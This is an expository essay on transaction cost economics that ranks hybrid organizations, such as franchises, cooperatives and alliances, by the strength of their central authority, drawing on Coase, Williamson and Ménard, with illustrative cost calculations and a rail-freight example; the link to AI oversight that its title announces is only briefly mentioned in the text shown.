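# Ranking hybrid organizations by the strength of their central authority, and what the ranking offers the design of AI oversight

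## Markets, firms and the hybrids between them

In a hybrid organization, legally separate parties pool some of their assets and decisions while each keeps its own property and profits. Examples include franchise chains, farm cooperatives and airline alliances. The concept comes from transaction cost economics, which compares ways of organizing an exchange by the cost of setting it up and keeping it going. Economists in this field place hybrids between the market, where independent parties trade at a price, and the firm, where managers can give orders. Some also rank hybrids by how much authority the partners give to a central body, from networks that rely on trust to formal governing bodies with their own sanctions. The ranking is relevant to AI oversight because its designers face a similar choice of whether to leave a decision to the system, give it to a person, or divide it between the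 two.

### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s described an economy that prices coordinate without central direction. If labor or steel earns more in one use than in another, it moves to the better-paid use until the difference disappears. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a workman changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". This raised the field's founding question of why production relies so much on orders when it could in principle run on prices alone.

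Ronald Coase answered that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find the relevant prices and then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by making one contract with a worker, who agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for pay. Coase saw a similar advantage in leaving the details of long-term supply contracts open, because the further ahead a buyer contracts, the less he can say about what he will want. The parties agree only on the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase thought this flexibility mattered more for labor than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main terms in advance.

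That leaves the question of why one big firm does not carry out all production. Coase's explanation rested mainly on the limits of management. As an entrepreneur takes on more transactions, each additional one tends to cost more to organize, and he makes more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organize it. Coase conceded that there is no sharp line between a firm and other relationships, which differ in how much one party directs the other. He mentioned weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent power and shop-room and obtain looms and yarn on credit.

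For decades economists did little with the argument. In *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), the American economist Oliver Williamson repeats Coase's remark that the paper was "much cited and little used" between 1937 and 1972. Williamson explained part of the trouble in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). Transaction costs turn up everywhere, so an economist can invoke one to account for any arrangement after the fact. To make predictions, economists need costs that differ between forms of organization, and features of transactions that they can identify beforehand. Williamson built a theory with testable predictions on Coase's argument by proposing that parties choose the form that handles each kind of transaction at least cost, a hypothesis called discrete alignment.

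### A buyer, a supplier and a special tool

Suppose a maker of hospital beds buys parts from a small metal workshop. Each delivery is a transaction, meaning the transfer of a good, service or task from one party to another. Williamson used the transaction as his basic unit of analysis, following John R. Commons, an institutional economist of the early twentieth century, who held that the unit must contain conflict, mutuality and order. The bed maker and the workshop both gain from trading (mutuality), each would like the larger share of the gain (conflict), and something has to keep their dealings from breaking down (order).

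For ordinary screws, competition does this well enough. The workshop's machines could make screws for any customer, and the bed maker can order them from a dozen other suppliers. If either becomes difficult, the other can go elsewhere at little loss.

To press the bed's folding hinge, however, the workshop has to buy a steel die, a tool that shapes only this part, for $100,000. Nobody else would pay more than $10,000 for it. Asset specificity is the value an investment loses when it leaves the relationship for which its owner made it, which for the die is $90,000. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, illustrates the idea with Fisher Body, which in 1919 greatly expanded its capacity to build car bodies for General Motors. There was no spot market for car bodies, so if General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers at once and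 without cost. Economists dispute much of what followed between the two companies, but the illustration does not depend on those later events.

Buying the die weakens the workshop's bargaining position, because walking away afterwards brings in only $10,000. The bed maker could demand one price cut after another, and the workshop would still do better by staying as long as the remaining orders returned more than $10,000 above running costs. Economists call this a holdup. The bed maker is exposed too. If it has designed the bed around the hinge, and a new supplier would need six months to make another die, the workshop can ask for more money just when the beds are due. Each company's specific investments are now worth little without the other company, a situation Williamson calls bilateral dependency.

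A careful contract cannot fully solve the problem, because nobody can write one that covers everything. Williamson adopted Herbert Simon's view of people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so", and concluded that all complex contracts are incomplete, meaning that they have no clause for some of the situations that later arise. Suppose the hinge contract fixes price, quantity and quality for five years, and in the second year hospitals begin to ask for beds that hold heavier patients. The hinge must be thicker and somebody must pay to recut the die, but the contract has no clause for this.

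Such a gap leaves room for opportunism, taking advantage of a partner by deceit, by shirking or by exploiting holes in the agreement. The workshop might quote double the true cost of recutting, knowing that the bed maker cannot check. Williamson expected defection of this kind when a disturbance raises the stakes. Ménard (2021), in *Hybrids*, a survey of thirty years of research, reports an objection going back to the economist Oliver Hart that all economic models presume self-interest, yet well-organized markets can keep people from behaving opportunistically, and contracts can be incomplete even when the parties are rational. Deliveries can also stop without any opportunism, while the two owners honestly disagree about whether the thicker hinge is the old product at a higher cost or a new product at a new price.

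Merger is one way out. If the bed maker buys the workshop, a manager tells the toolroom to recut the die, and nobody argues over the bill because the same company pays it either way. Fiat means settling a question by order like this, without the other party's consent. But the workshop's former owner now draws a salary and no longer keeps what he saves on steel, so the company has to pay people to watch expenses he used to watch himself. Williamson's theory began in 1971 with this trade-off. Simple market contracts suit generic assets, but hierarchy, his word for organization by command, gains the advantage as dependence grows and failures to adapt become more expensive.

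### The hybrid as a third form

At first Williamson had little time for anything in between. In his 1975 book, as Ménard recounts, he described intermediate contracts as ambiguous and considered them unstable. Ten years later he had changed his mind and wrote that transactions in the middle range "are much more common". Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, then placed the hybrid beside the market and the hierarchy as a generic form, with its own means of coordination and its own ability to adapt. Four features separate the forms:

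| Feature | Market | Hybrid | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Terms settled in advance, with the courts as backstop | Flexible terms, with arbitration if talks fail | Management settles internal disputes itself |
| Way of adapting | Each party alone, in response to prices | Partly alone, partly together | Together, under management's direction |
| Administrative control | Little | Intermediate | Extensive |
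| Strength of incentives | Strong | Semi-strong | Weak |

Contract law is the feature Williamson worked out most fully. His chapter *The Governance of Contractual Relations* describes the pure market case with a phrase from the legal scholar Ian Macneil, "sharp in by clear agreement; sharp out by clear performance". Buying screws is like that, and it hardly matters who sells them. Under what Williamson called forbearance, courts leave disputes between a firm's departments to senior managers, who act as the firm's own court of appeal.

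The hybrid's contract falls between these. According to Williamson, whom Ménard quotes, it allows for disturbances that nobody can specify in advance, provides a zone of tolerance within which the parties absorb small misalignments, requires a party that wants an adjustment to disclose information and justify its claim, and provides for arbitration if the parties cannot agree. In the hinge case, the two companies might agree that the workshop bears any cost increase of up to 5 percent. For a larger increase, the workshop must show the bed maker its accounts before asking for a higher price, and if they still disagree after a month, an engineer whom both trust decides.

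The other features follow from who owns what. A trader on a market keeps the gains from reacting quickly to a price, so incentives are strong and little administration is needed. A manager in a large firm keeps few of those gains, and the firm makes up for it with supervision and procedure, which cost money but allow many people to adapt together. Partners in a hybrid give up some of the trader's incentive in return for better coordination, but they keep more of it than managers do by accepting less cooperation than a single hierarchy would secure.

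Hybrids typically struggle to adapt when circumstances change. The buyer of screws can order from someone else. The bed maker cannot do that with the hinge, because neither company can leave without losing most of what it has invested. It also cannot order the die recut, as the head of a merged company could, because the workshop owns the die and may refuse. The two companies must therefore agree on how to adapt, which takes time and becomes a heavier burden the more often conditions change. The contract's rules on tolerance, disclosure and arbitration are meant to make agreement easier.

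Williamson gave the hybrid an intermediate value on all four features. Ménard thinks this description offers limited insight into what is specific to hybrids, even though Williamson himself insisted that they are not a loose mixture of market and hierarchy. In *Both Market and Hierarchy*, Makadok and Coff object to the idea of a single continuum because they think it ignores forms that resemble markets in some respects and hierarchies in others. A restaurant franchisee, for instance, may keep the profits like an independent owner yet follow the franchisor's manual as closely as an employee would. This is a serious objection to ranking hybrids, since a ranking puts them on one line, but it has less force against a ranking based on one feature, such as how far the partners have centralized their decisions.

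### A cost comparison with invented numbers

Discrete alignment predicts that each form will be cheapest for some range of transactions. A small calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how that can happen. Let k stand for asset specificity, with k = 0 for the screws and higher values for more specialized investments. Suppose that the total cost of governing a transaction, including bargaining, monitoring and the losses when the parties fail to adapt, is

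- 2 + 6k on the market,
- 7 + 2k in a hybrid,
- 10.5 + 0.5k in a firm.

The constant in each formula is the cost of the form when k is zero, with nothing specific to the relationship at stake. It is small for the market, which needs almost no administration, and large for the firm, which has to pay supervisors and has weaker incentives even then. The number that multiplies k is how fast costs rise as the parties come to depend on each other. They rise steeply on the market, because two companies that cannot easily part have no agreed way to settle disputes.

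| k | Market | Hybrid | Firm | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 10.5 | Market |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 | Market |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 11.5 | Hybrid |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 12 | Firm |

The market and the hybrid cost the same when 2 + 6k = 7 + 2k, which gives k = 1.25. The hybrid and the firm cost the same when 7 + 2k = 10.5 + 0.5k, which gives k of about 2.33. The market is therefore cheapest below 1.25, the hybrid from there to about 2.33, and the firm above that. If the parties could choose only between markets and firms, they would switch at a k of about 1.55, where each costs about 11.3. A hybrid would handle the same transaction for about 10.1.

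The hybrid may not be the cheapest form even at intermediate levels of specificity. If its constant rises from 7 to 8.5, perhaps because arbitration is slow and expensive, it costs about 11.6 at a k of 1.55 and is not the cheapest form at any level of specificity. Ménard likewise argues that hybrids improve efficiency only as long as the partners put an appropriate mode of governance in place. An economist who observes few hybrids in an industry therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its assets are all generic or highly specific, or whether its firms have not found a workable way to govern the middle range.

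The upper end of the scale is also less settled than the three lines suggest. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration*, a reconsideration of Williamson's hypothesis, acknowledges that many empirical papers support the link between specific assets and merger. But it argues that high specificity need not lead firms to merge, and can even encourage them to stay separate, when investments have several dimensions and the parties' outside options matter. The lines also make k look easier to measure than it is. Researchers have to judge whether one investment is more specific than another, so predictions about which transactions will move toward the firm are safer than predictions about exactly where they will cross over.

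### Who decides and who owns

When the bed maker buys the workshop, it acquires both property rights and decision rights. Property rights give a party legal control of an asset and of the returns from it, while decision rights let it direct how people use the asset. Different parties often hold the two kinds of rights, as when a haulage company directs a leased truck that belongs to a bank, and a hybrid depends on separating them.

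Ménard sets this out with two firms. Firm 1 has assets A and a, and firm 2 has B and b. Each firm needs its capital-letter asset for its core business, while the small-letter assets may earn more if the firms use them jointly. Each asset comes with a decision right and an expected payoff. In the hinge example, A is the workshop's general-purpose presses and a is the die, while B is the bed maker's assembly plant and b is its hinge design and testing rig. Ménard focuses on the case where a and b yield nothing unless the firms use them together.

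In a market, each firm makes all the decisions about its own assets and sells or leases their use, and no one has authority over both firms. A merger puts A, a, B and b under a single authority. What Ménard calls a strategic center, an entity with discretionary power to coordinate, such as a board of directors, makes the final decisions about all of them. In a hybrid, the firms coordinate only their decisions about a and b. They may do so through a joint committee or, where central authority is stronger, through a strategic center with power over the pooled assets only. A committee of two engineers, one from each company, could send the die for recutting in August but could not tell the workshop which other customers to serve. The workshop would still own the die, though it would no longer decide alone what to do with it.

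Each partner also remains a residual claimant, meaning it keeps whatever income is left after paying everyone with a fixed claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the presses earn 50 a year, the bed plant 200, and the die and the design together 30. A merged company would collect all 280. In a hybrid, the workshop keeps its 50, the bed maker keeps its 200, and they divide the 30 by some rule, so the workshop's owner has the same reason as before to run his presses well. Dividing the 30 is difficult because the presses also make hinges and other customers' parts, and the partners will find it hard to tell how much labor and power went into the joint product. According to Ménard, such measurement problems affect rent-sharing wherever pooled investments overlap with the partners' other activities.

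According to Ménard, firms accept the difficulty for two main reasons. The first is the value of co-specialized investments, which partners make to complement each other, as when one firm supplies a component that another builds into its product. The second is uncertainty. Partners who share resources can absorb shocks that would hurt either of them alone, and because their contract is deliberately incomplete, they can adjust to unforeseen events without putting themselves under one another's command. They may still compete in the rest of their business. *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2004), an earlier review, found the same regularities across subcontracting, franchising, cooperatives and alliances, where partners with distinct property rights pool resources, leave much of their contracts open and continue to compete.

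The later survey also allows for some pooling of property, since partners sometimes buy an asset together, as the bed maker and the workshop might have bought the die. Ménard therefore defines hybrids as arrangements in which two or more partners pool strategic decision rights and some property rights, while their organizations "remain legally distinct and keep autonomous control over key assets".

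## How hybrids are ranked by the strength of their center

Suppose the bed maker and the workshop want someone to look after the die and hinge design they have pooled. They could each name an engineer and let the two settle questions by telephone. Or they could set up an office with its own manager and give it the power to decide when the die needs recutting and to fine a company that ignores the decision. Both arrangements are hybrids, but only the office has authority over the partners. Claude Ménard has ranked hybrids by the strength of this authority since 2004 and has revised the ranking several times.

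### Four forms in 2004

In his review of that year, Ménard called such devices private governments and distinguished their authority from hierarchy. The head of a company can ultimately decide about everything the company owns, whereas a private government decides only the matters that the partners have deliberately handed over. The partners keep some equality among themselves because none of them is another's employee.

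Ménard placed hybrids that rely mainly on trust closest to the market. The partners decide separately and coordinate loosely, through reciprocity and their influence on one another. His idea of trust includes more than goodwill. Partners who expect to continue dealing with each other have a practical reason to keep their word, and specific people, often managers each company appoints for the purpose, maintain the relationship day to day. The two engineers on the telephone would belong in this group.

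Relational networks are somewhat tighter. Ménard compared them to a club with formal rules and conventions, in which a member's standing depends on past conduct, recognized skills and social ties. An example would be ten workshops that adopt a written code on lending each other tools and stop lending to anyone who breaks it.

Under leadership, one firm gains authority over the others because it has skills they lack or holds a key position in the production sequence. Long-term subcontracting is the usual example. If every part of a hospital bed passes through the bed maker's assembly plant, the bed maker can set tolerances and delivery dates for all its suppliers, although the suppliers still own their machines and have the formal right to refuse them.

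Hybrids with a formal government are the closest to the firm. In these hybrids, such as joint ventures, the partners assign a significant share of their decisions to a nearly autonomous body, which Ménard likened to a private bureau with some features of a hierarchy.

He found a similar gradation in how partners divide their joint gains. Some rely on reputation, so that a partner who takes too much loses future business. Others appoint negotiators or arbitrators. The most formal solution is a body of delegates, and Ménard described one that grew out of a leader-led arrangement. A company had created a brand of high-quality canned vegetables, buying the produce from farmers under contract. As the brand succeeded, the company had to monitor thousands of contracts at high cost. The farmers now belong to several producer organizations that negotiate for them. A joint committee of four delegates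 from these organizations and two from the company settles disputes, fills gaps in the contracts and negotiates the division of gains. The number of partners seems to have been a major reason for this change, although Ménard explains stronger centers mainly by dependence and uncertainty.

### From one scale to two

Ménard's *Hybrid Organizations* (2011), a chapter for a companion to transaction cost economics, kept four forms but arranged them by the cost of governing them. From lowest to highest cost, they are informational networks, relational agreements, leadership and a formal center. Shared information replaces trust as the defining feature of the weakest form. Partners share it through, for example, joint logistics, common buying procedures or shared technical standards, which lets them watch each other and leaves less room for cheating.

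Ménard attributed the rising cost to the concentration of property rights over relationship-specific assets, of decisions, and of control over the gains left after other claims. Each kind of concentration makes it easier for partners to coordinate but raises administrative costs. Partners who want the largest net gain from their joint activity should therefore choose the cheapest form that coordinates them well enough.

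Two other points in the chapter do not fit neatly on one scale. First, a center can get its power from the partners, as when parent companies delegate decisions to a joint venture, or it can impose its rules on those who join, as a franchisor does. Two centers may be equally strong even though their partners have very different chances of changing the rules. Second, an outside authority can hold a hybrid together. The European Commission, for instance, started the network of firms that developed Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Ménard listed such outside regulators among the mechanisms of governance but not among his four forms.

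By the 2021 survey, Ménard was using a diagram with two axes, revised from one he had drawn for a handbook chapter, *Hybrid Modes of Organization*. One axis shows how tightly the partners control the property rights attached to their pooled resources, and the other shows how far they centralize decisions. He expects partners to tighten control over property rights as the pooled resources become more specific, and to centralize decisions as those resources need more coordination. Efficient arrangements therefore lie along a curve that rises from the market to the firm, with hybrids in three groups along its middle.

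| | 2004 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the market | Trust | Informational networks | Information-based networks and loose alliances |
| Between | Relational networks, then leadership | Relational agreements, then leadership | Delegated decisions, usually with an independent third party |
| Near the firm | Formal government | Formal center | Formal strategic center |

The ranking no longer has a group named leadership. In the new middle group, partners keep full control of their core assets but make some investments specific to the relationship, which require them to delegate significant decisions. They tend to rely on an independent third party to manage tensions, such as the public or semi-public organizations that certify the origin and quality of European food, or a private body that sets voluntary standards.

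Ménard also ranked trust lowest in 2004, but by 2021 he had come to think that relational contracting, meaning agreements that no court can enforce and that the parties keep for the sake of future dealings, is found in hybrids of every kind. He adds that even partners with a formal center, the strongest kind, rely mainly on close informal relationships to overcome the difficulty of dividing their gains.

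Some cases have also changed places in the ranking. In 2004 Ménard described airline alliances, whose members coordinate schedules, maintenance and frequent-flyer programs, as close to standard contractual practice. In 2021 he gave them as an example of hybrids close to an integrated firm. The alliances may have become more integrated in the meantime, or he may have weighed the same features differently. A label like "alliance" covers many degrees of authority, so researchers need to say which decisions a center controls before they can place a case reliably.

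Three levels are still easy to tell apart in practice. In a trust-based network, nobody decides for the others, and the partners coordinate through reciprocity, reputation and shared information. In a leader-led network, one partner directs the rest because of its skills or position. A governing body is a separate entity with its own rules and sanctions, to which the partners hand a defined set of decisions. The third parties of 2021 are harder to place. A food certifier that can withdraw a label has a serious sanction, but it may decide only whether a product meets the standard.

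### Why partners would accept a stronger center

Ménard's main proposition in 2004 was that partners who depend more on each other run a greater risk of opportunism and therefore accept tighter control. A center reduces this risk in ways that a contract cannot. If the workshop quotes double the true cost of recutting the die, a central office with access to both companies' accounts can check the figure. It can also penalize the workshop immediately, while the bed maker alone would have to sue or threaten to leave.

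The form of a hybrid also depends on how its partners become dependent on each other. If each company develops its own specialized assets, as with the workshop's die and the bed maker's design, the form stays fairly open and depends on how strongly the assets complement each other. If the companies buy an asset together, they immediately become strongly dependent on each other. Ménard thought that human assets, such as staff who have learned how a partner works, often mattered more than physical ones. A brand is also an asset that partners depend on. A franchisee who serves stale food keeps the money he saves, while every outlet in the chain shares the damage to its name, so franchisors write restrictive contracts and supervise closely.

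Ménard cites research by Anoop Madhok and Stephen Tallman, who found that companies tend not to recognize in advance how much they will have to invest in a relationship. They notice their dependence only afterwards, when adapting may provoke serious conflict. Companies that underestimate their dependence will probably choose too weak a center at first and have to strengthen it during a dispute.

Uncertainty causes a different problem, which Ménard called miscoordination, and it can arise even between honest partners. He traced it to inputs, output and the production process. Inputs may come from outside suppliers whose goods nobody can trace, as happened with cattle feed and mad cow disease. Demand for the output may change faster than the partners can adjust. In production, partners share only some of their resources, so they may be unable to find out why something failed. If a hinge cracks,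 the cause could be the steel, the design, the die or the presses, which the workshop also uses for other customers. The bed maker and the workshop may then disagree in good faith about who should pay.

For Ménard, uncertainty matters when it is consequential, meaning that a change can be so large that the existing agreement no longer settles what to do. If only the price of steel varies, the companies can tie the price of hinges to a steel index and need no center. A change like the thicker hinge, which the contract doesn't cover, is consequential. The partners must then adapt together, control quality, and guard against opportunism that the confusion makes hard to detect. Ménard considered how strong these three needs are a very good predictor of how far partners centralize.

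### One cause or two

Ménard's 2004 review is inconsistent about how dependence and uncertainty combine. In summing up, he says that partners lean toward contract-based arrangements when only one is present, and that governance becomes "much more authoritarian" when both are. Yet shortly before, he says that consequential uncertainty can create contractual hazards even when assets are standardized, and that partners then need much tighter coordination, close to that of an integrated firm. He mentions building contractors and the premium end of the French poultry industry.

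One way to reconcile the passages is to count more than equipment as specific assets. A builder's tools may be standard, but a crew that has learned how a particular contractor works is worth more to that contractor than to anyone else. Poultry producers may use ordinary sheds but share a quality label whose reputation is a specific asset. On this reading, the builders and poultry producers face both dependence and uncertainty, so the summary is correct. This also agrees with Ménard's remark that without at least minimal dependence there would be no hybrid, properly speaking.

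Counting skills and reputation as forms of dependence makes the claim hard to test, however, because a researcher who already knows that a hybrid has a strong center can nearly always find a skill or reputation that ties its members together. Williamson's complaint about after-the-fact explanations applies here too. To test whether dependence predicts the form of governance, researchers would have to measure human and reputational dependence before they look at that form.

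The opposite case, dependence without much uncertainty, is also unclear. Ménard's main proposition implies tighter control as investments become more specific, while his summary implies a contract. He describes growers of labeled tomatoes and beans who invest in meeting the label's requirements but can switch to other crops, and who choose arrangements close to the market. Their case supports the summary only in part, because being able to switch reduces their dependence as well as their uncertainty.

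Ménard's 2004 diagram shows only asset specificity and leaves uncertainty implicit, though he wrote that uncertainty was a distinct variable that should enter the model explicitly. Uncertainty is not on either axis of the 2021 diagram, where the specificity of the pooled resources underlies both the control of property and the centralization of decisions. It appears in that survey mainly as a reason for choosing a hybrid at all. The prediction about dependence is therefore better developed than the one about uncertainty, and the safest version of the latter is that uncertainty strengthens the effect of dependence that already exists.

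### Five cost lines

The earlier cost comparison used one line for all hybrids, 7 + 2k, where k stands for asset specificity. Let that line now stand for a leader-led network, and add two more with equally invented numbers:

- a trust-based network costs 4 + 4k,
- a governing body costs 9 + k.

A trust-based network has almost no staff or procedures to pay for, so its constant is low. But its partners have little protection, so the cost of disputes climbs quickly as they come to depend on one another. A governing body needs offices, inspectors and rules whatever the partners have at stake, but once it exists, further dependence adds little cost. The constants rise with the strength of the center, as one would expect from Ménard's 2011 chapter.

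| k | Market | Trust-based network | Leader-led network | Governing body | Firm | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 10.75 | Market |
| 1.25 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 11.13 | Trust-based network |
| 1.75 | 12.5 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.75 | 11.38 | Leader-led network |
| 2.5 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.75 | Governing body |
| 3.5 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12.5 | 12.25 | Firm |

Neighboring forms cost the same at four points:

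- market and trust-based network: 2 + 6k = 4 + 4k, so k = 1,
- trust-based and leader-led network: 4 + 4k = 7 + 2k, so k = 1.5,
- leader-led network and governing body: 7 + 2k = 9 + k, so k = 2,
- governing body and firm: 9 + k = 10.5 + 0.5k, so k = 3.

The middle range widens from 1.25–2.33 (the upper figure is approximate) with a single kind of hybrid to 1–3 with three kinds, nearly doubling. Partners near the lower end no longer have to take on a leader they do not need, and partners near the upper end can get more protection without merging. A survey that lumps all hybrids together could therefore underestimate how much dependence separate firms can manage.

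In this example, choosing a form next to the best one in the ranking adds little cost. At k = 1.75, the leader-led network costs 10.5. A governing body costs 10.75, about 2 percent more, while trading on the market costs 19 percent more. If real costs are anything like this, competition would put little pressure on partners to correct small mistakes, and partners with similar needs could keep different forms for a long time. Ménard has noted that different hybrids do coexist in the same industries, which he considers a puzzle.

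The number of steps is not robust either. If the constant for the leader-led network rose from 7 to 7.5, that network would never be the cheapest form. Partners would move directly from trust to a governing body at k of about 1.67, where both forms cost about 10.7. Ménard's count of forms fell from four to three between 2011 and 2021, and the theory of discrete alignment does not determine the right number.

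### When conditions keep changing

Only k varies in these formulas. Williamson thought that the frequency of disturbances also mattered, and his view seems to conflict with Ménard's. *“Disturbances” in Transaction Cost Economics* (2007), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, summarizes his 1991 argument that parties abandon hybrids for markets or hierarchies as disturbances become more frequent, because each disturbance gives a partner in an incomplete contract another opening to renegotiate opportunistically. Ménard expects uncertainty to push partners toward a stronger hybrid, and counts the ability to absorb shocks among the reasons for forming a hybrid.

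Ménard and Williamson can both be right, depending on how many unforeseen changes occur each year. Hybrid partners have to agree on every such change, and they agree more quickly when the center has its own decision rules. Suppose k is again 1.75, and each unforeseen change in a year costs another 0.3 to settle in a leader-led network, 0.1 under a governing body and 0.05 in a firm. With no changes, the leader-led network is cheapest at 10.5. With five, it costs 12, the governing body 11.25 and the firm about 11.6, so the partners should strengthen their center, as Ménard predicts. With twenty, the governing body costs 12.75 and the firm about 12.4, so a merger is cheapest, as Williamson predicts.

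The result depends heavily on how much the governing body speeds up agreement. If it needed 0.25 per change, only slightly less than a leader, it would never be cheapest at this k. The leader-led network would be cheapest up to about three changes a year, and the firm beyond that. In practice, the partners would have to ask whether the body can settle a change by majority vote or needs every member's consent.

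At lower levels of dependence, the market gains instead. At k = 1.25, a trust-based network costs 9 and the market costs 9.5. If each change costs the network 0.4 more than it costs independent traders, who can look for another supplier, the network becomes more expensive than the market at the second change.

The blog post reasonably criticizes Williamson for using the frequency of disturbances as his variable. Partners can write a clause for changes they expect, however often these occur, so their ability to anticipate a disturbance should matter more than its frequency. A steel price that changes every week does little harm to a contract that indexes the price, whereas a single unexpected safety rule for hospital beds could stop deliveries. This is close to Ménard's idea of consequential uncertainty. The post also notes that there was virtually no empirical work on the question, so Williamson's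 claim was an untested deduction, at least as of 2007.

### Whether hybrids can be ranked at all

Some economists doubt that hybrids have enough in common for a general theory. Scott Masten, who edited a 1996 book of case studies, a third of it on hybrids, concluded that their nature, their advantages and the rules that shape them "must be assessed on a case-by-case basis". Ménard replied that either hybrids are a family of forms that needs a theory, or the word is an empty label and the theories of markets and firms must explain each case. He then pointed to regularities he had found across the cases, such as pooled resources and open contracts.

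Those shared features show that hybrids can be distinguished from markets and firms, but not that a ranking can predict which hybrid a given set of partners will choose. Masten denied something closer to the second claim, and only evidence on partners' choices can settle it. Ménard concedes that no typology of hybrids has won general acceptance.

Geoffrey Hodgson (2002), in *The Legal Nature of the Firm*, objects to the concept of a hybrid. He defines a firm by its legal status, as a single person in law whose boundary lies where it makes contracts with other persons. He discusses the economist Steven Cheung's example of a landlord who hires a building contractor, who hires a flooring contractor, who hires a smaller firm to lay the wood. Cheung used it to argue that one cannot say where one firm ends and another begins. Hodgson counts four firms, each with its own contracts.

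Hodgson also rejects the idea of markets inside firms. Coase had found "a kind of market" in Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, whose control room asked regional centers to quote prices for supplying power. Hodgson answered that the centers were divisions of the Board, which owned the electricity throughout, so they weren't selling it anything. He thinks economists see hybrids of firm and market because they overlook a third possibility, relational exchange, in which separate firms trade with each other over long periods on the basis of trust and shared knowledge.

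Much of this dispute is about words. Ménard agrees that legal status is the key to identifying firms, and his definition of hybrids keeps the parties legally distinct. Hodgson would usually call such a hybrid relational exchange. Hodgson also speaks of "different degrees of relational exchange", and his argument is compatible with ranking those degrees by how much the parties centralize.

Hodgson's legal test is useful at the upper end of the ranking, where a strong governing body can look like the head office of a merged company. Ménard's simple way to tell them apart is that a member of a hybrid can decide to leave, though at a cost, while a division of a firm cannot. Joint ventures are more complicated because a venture set up as a company is itself a firm in Hodgson's sense, owned by other firms. An observer then has to separate the venture's authority over its partners, which the ranking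 measures, from its ordinary management of its own staff.

Makadok and Coff (2009) argue against placing hybrids on a single continuum between market and firm. They model a principal who wants agents to cooperate across several tasks and can influence them through incentives, ownership and formal authority, which do not have to change together. If each could be only market-like or firm-like, there would be eight combinations, six of them mixtures. Moving from pure market to pure firm by changing one dimension at a time passes through only two of the six, so any single line leaves out most of the mixtures.

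How much this matters depends on whether the mechanisms reinforce one another. If strict supervision works well only when incentives are weak and one party owns the assets, then firms will adopt these features together, and few of the six mixtures will survive. Williamson assumed strong links of this kind. The organization theorist Anna Grandori has long argued that he exaggerated them and that many more combinations can work. Organizations and Markets' *What Are Hybrid Forms and How Can They Be Modeled?* (2007) supports her view, finding no strong theoretical or empirical reason for the links he assumed.

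Ménard has not answered Makadok and Coff at length. In 2021 he cited them, with Williamson, for the view that hybrids mix market-like and hierarchy-like properties, and said his own typology goes beyond it. Its two axes answer part of their objection, since they allow for partners who centralize decisions without giving up property to the same extent, as franchisees do. But he still expects efficient arrangements to lie along one curve, and his typology has no separate axis for incentives. A ranking by the strength of the center leaves incentives out entirely. Two governing bodies of equal power may pay their members quite differently, so the strength of a center is not enough to predict how hard its partners will work.

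Elsner, Hocker and Schwardt (2009), in *Simplistic vs. Complex Organization*, would add a dimension to the existing ones. They treat cooperation as a habit that firms learn through repeated dealings, and place it at the third corner of a triangle whose other corners are the market and the hierarchy. A supplier network around one large manufacturer can then combine hierarchy with a good deal of learned cooperation. They apply the triangle to one such network, DaimlerChrysler's in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and to the open-source project Linux. On this view, the label "trust-based" shows only that partners have no stronger center to fall back on, not how much they trust each other. The members of a governing body may trust one another just as much.

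## Coordination by trust: rail-freight managers and diamond dealers

American railroads once relied on a few trained managers to keep their dealings with large customers running smoothly. New York's diamond dealers rely on spoken agreements and on their standing in the trade. Ménard uses both as examples of hybrids at the weak end of the ranking. No central authority directs the partners in such hybrids, but in both cases the partners depended on more than goodwill.

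### Railroads that could not count on contracts

Suppose a railroad fits its boxcars with racks that hold the door panels of one car model. The racks are useless for other freight, so the railroad would normally want a long contract with the automaker before paying for them. Before 1980, the U.S. Interstate Commerce Act, according to Ménard, prohibited railroads and their customers from coordinating through contracts. Finsness (1982) notes in *Contract Rates by Railroads* that some companies signed contracts anyway, but "under a cloud as to their legality". Such a contract gave weak protection, since neither side could be sure that a court would uphold it.

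Shippers, the customers who send the freight, faced a similar risk. The Cato Institute's *The Track Record* describes a shipper who pays for an investment with no assurance that the railroad won't then raise its rates. Regulators could step in, but slowly, at high cost and with uncertain results. The Cato Institute, a think tank, favors deregulation and had a reason to stress the faults of the old system, but the hazard it describes is the familiar holdup problem, with the railroad in the stronger position.

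In his doctoral dissertation, *The Governance of Rail-Freight Contracts* (1981), the economist and lawyer Thomas Palay used case studies to examine how the two sides managed. He first sorted the contracts by the investments they required. Some needed only standardized investments, which a company could use with many partners, while others needed idiosyncratic ones, which suited a single partner. He looked at how the parties governed each contract only after this sorting.

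He generally found arrangements close to an ordinary market for standardized freight, and specialized arrangements for idiosyncratic freight, which he characterized by "trust relations" and the parties' awareness of their mutual interest. He also concluded that informal understandings were as much a part of the contract as its written terms, as the legal sociologist Stewart Macaulay had suggested years before.

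The order of his steps strengthens the study because it guards against explaining the governance after the fact. But he made both judgments himself, so his expectations could still have influenced the pairing.

### The go-betweens

Palay's later work, on railroads and automakers, describes the people who made these arrangements work. According to Ménard, the companies had to invest in training managers as well as in equipment. Managers needed time to learn how the other company worked, and this knowledge was a specific asset. The companies valued these go-betweens as problem-solvers. Palay described them as "high premium personnel with long memories, sound hearts" and a habit of looking both ways before crossing the street.

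The description lists three qualities the job required. A manager with a long memory can give way this year and expect the other side to give way next year. A manager with a sound heart does not exploit every opportunity. A manager who looks both ways considers how a decision will affect the other company before making it. Ménard suggests that hybrids in general may rely on such staff more than on lawyers because the staff cost less and provoke less confrontation.

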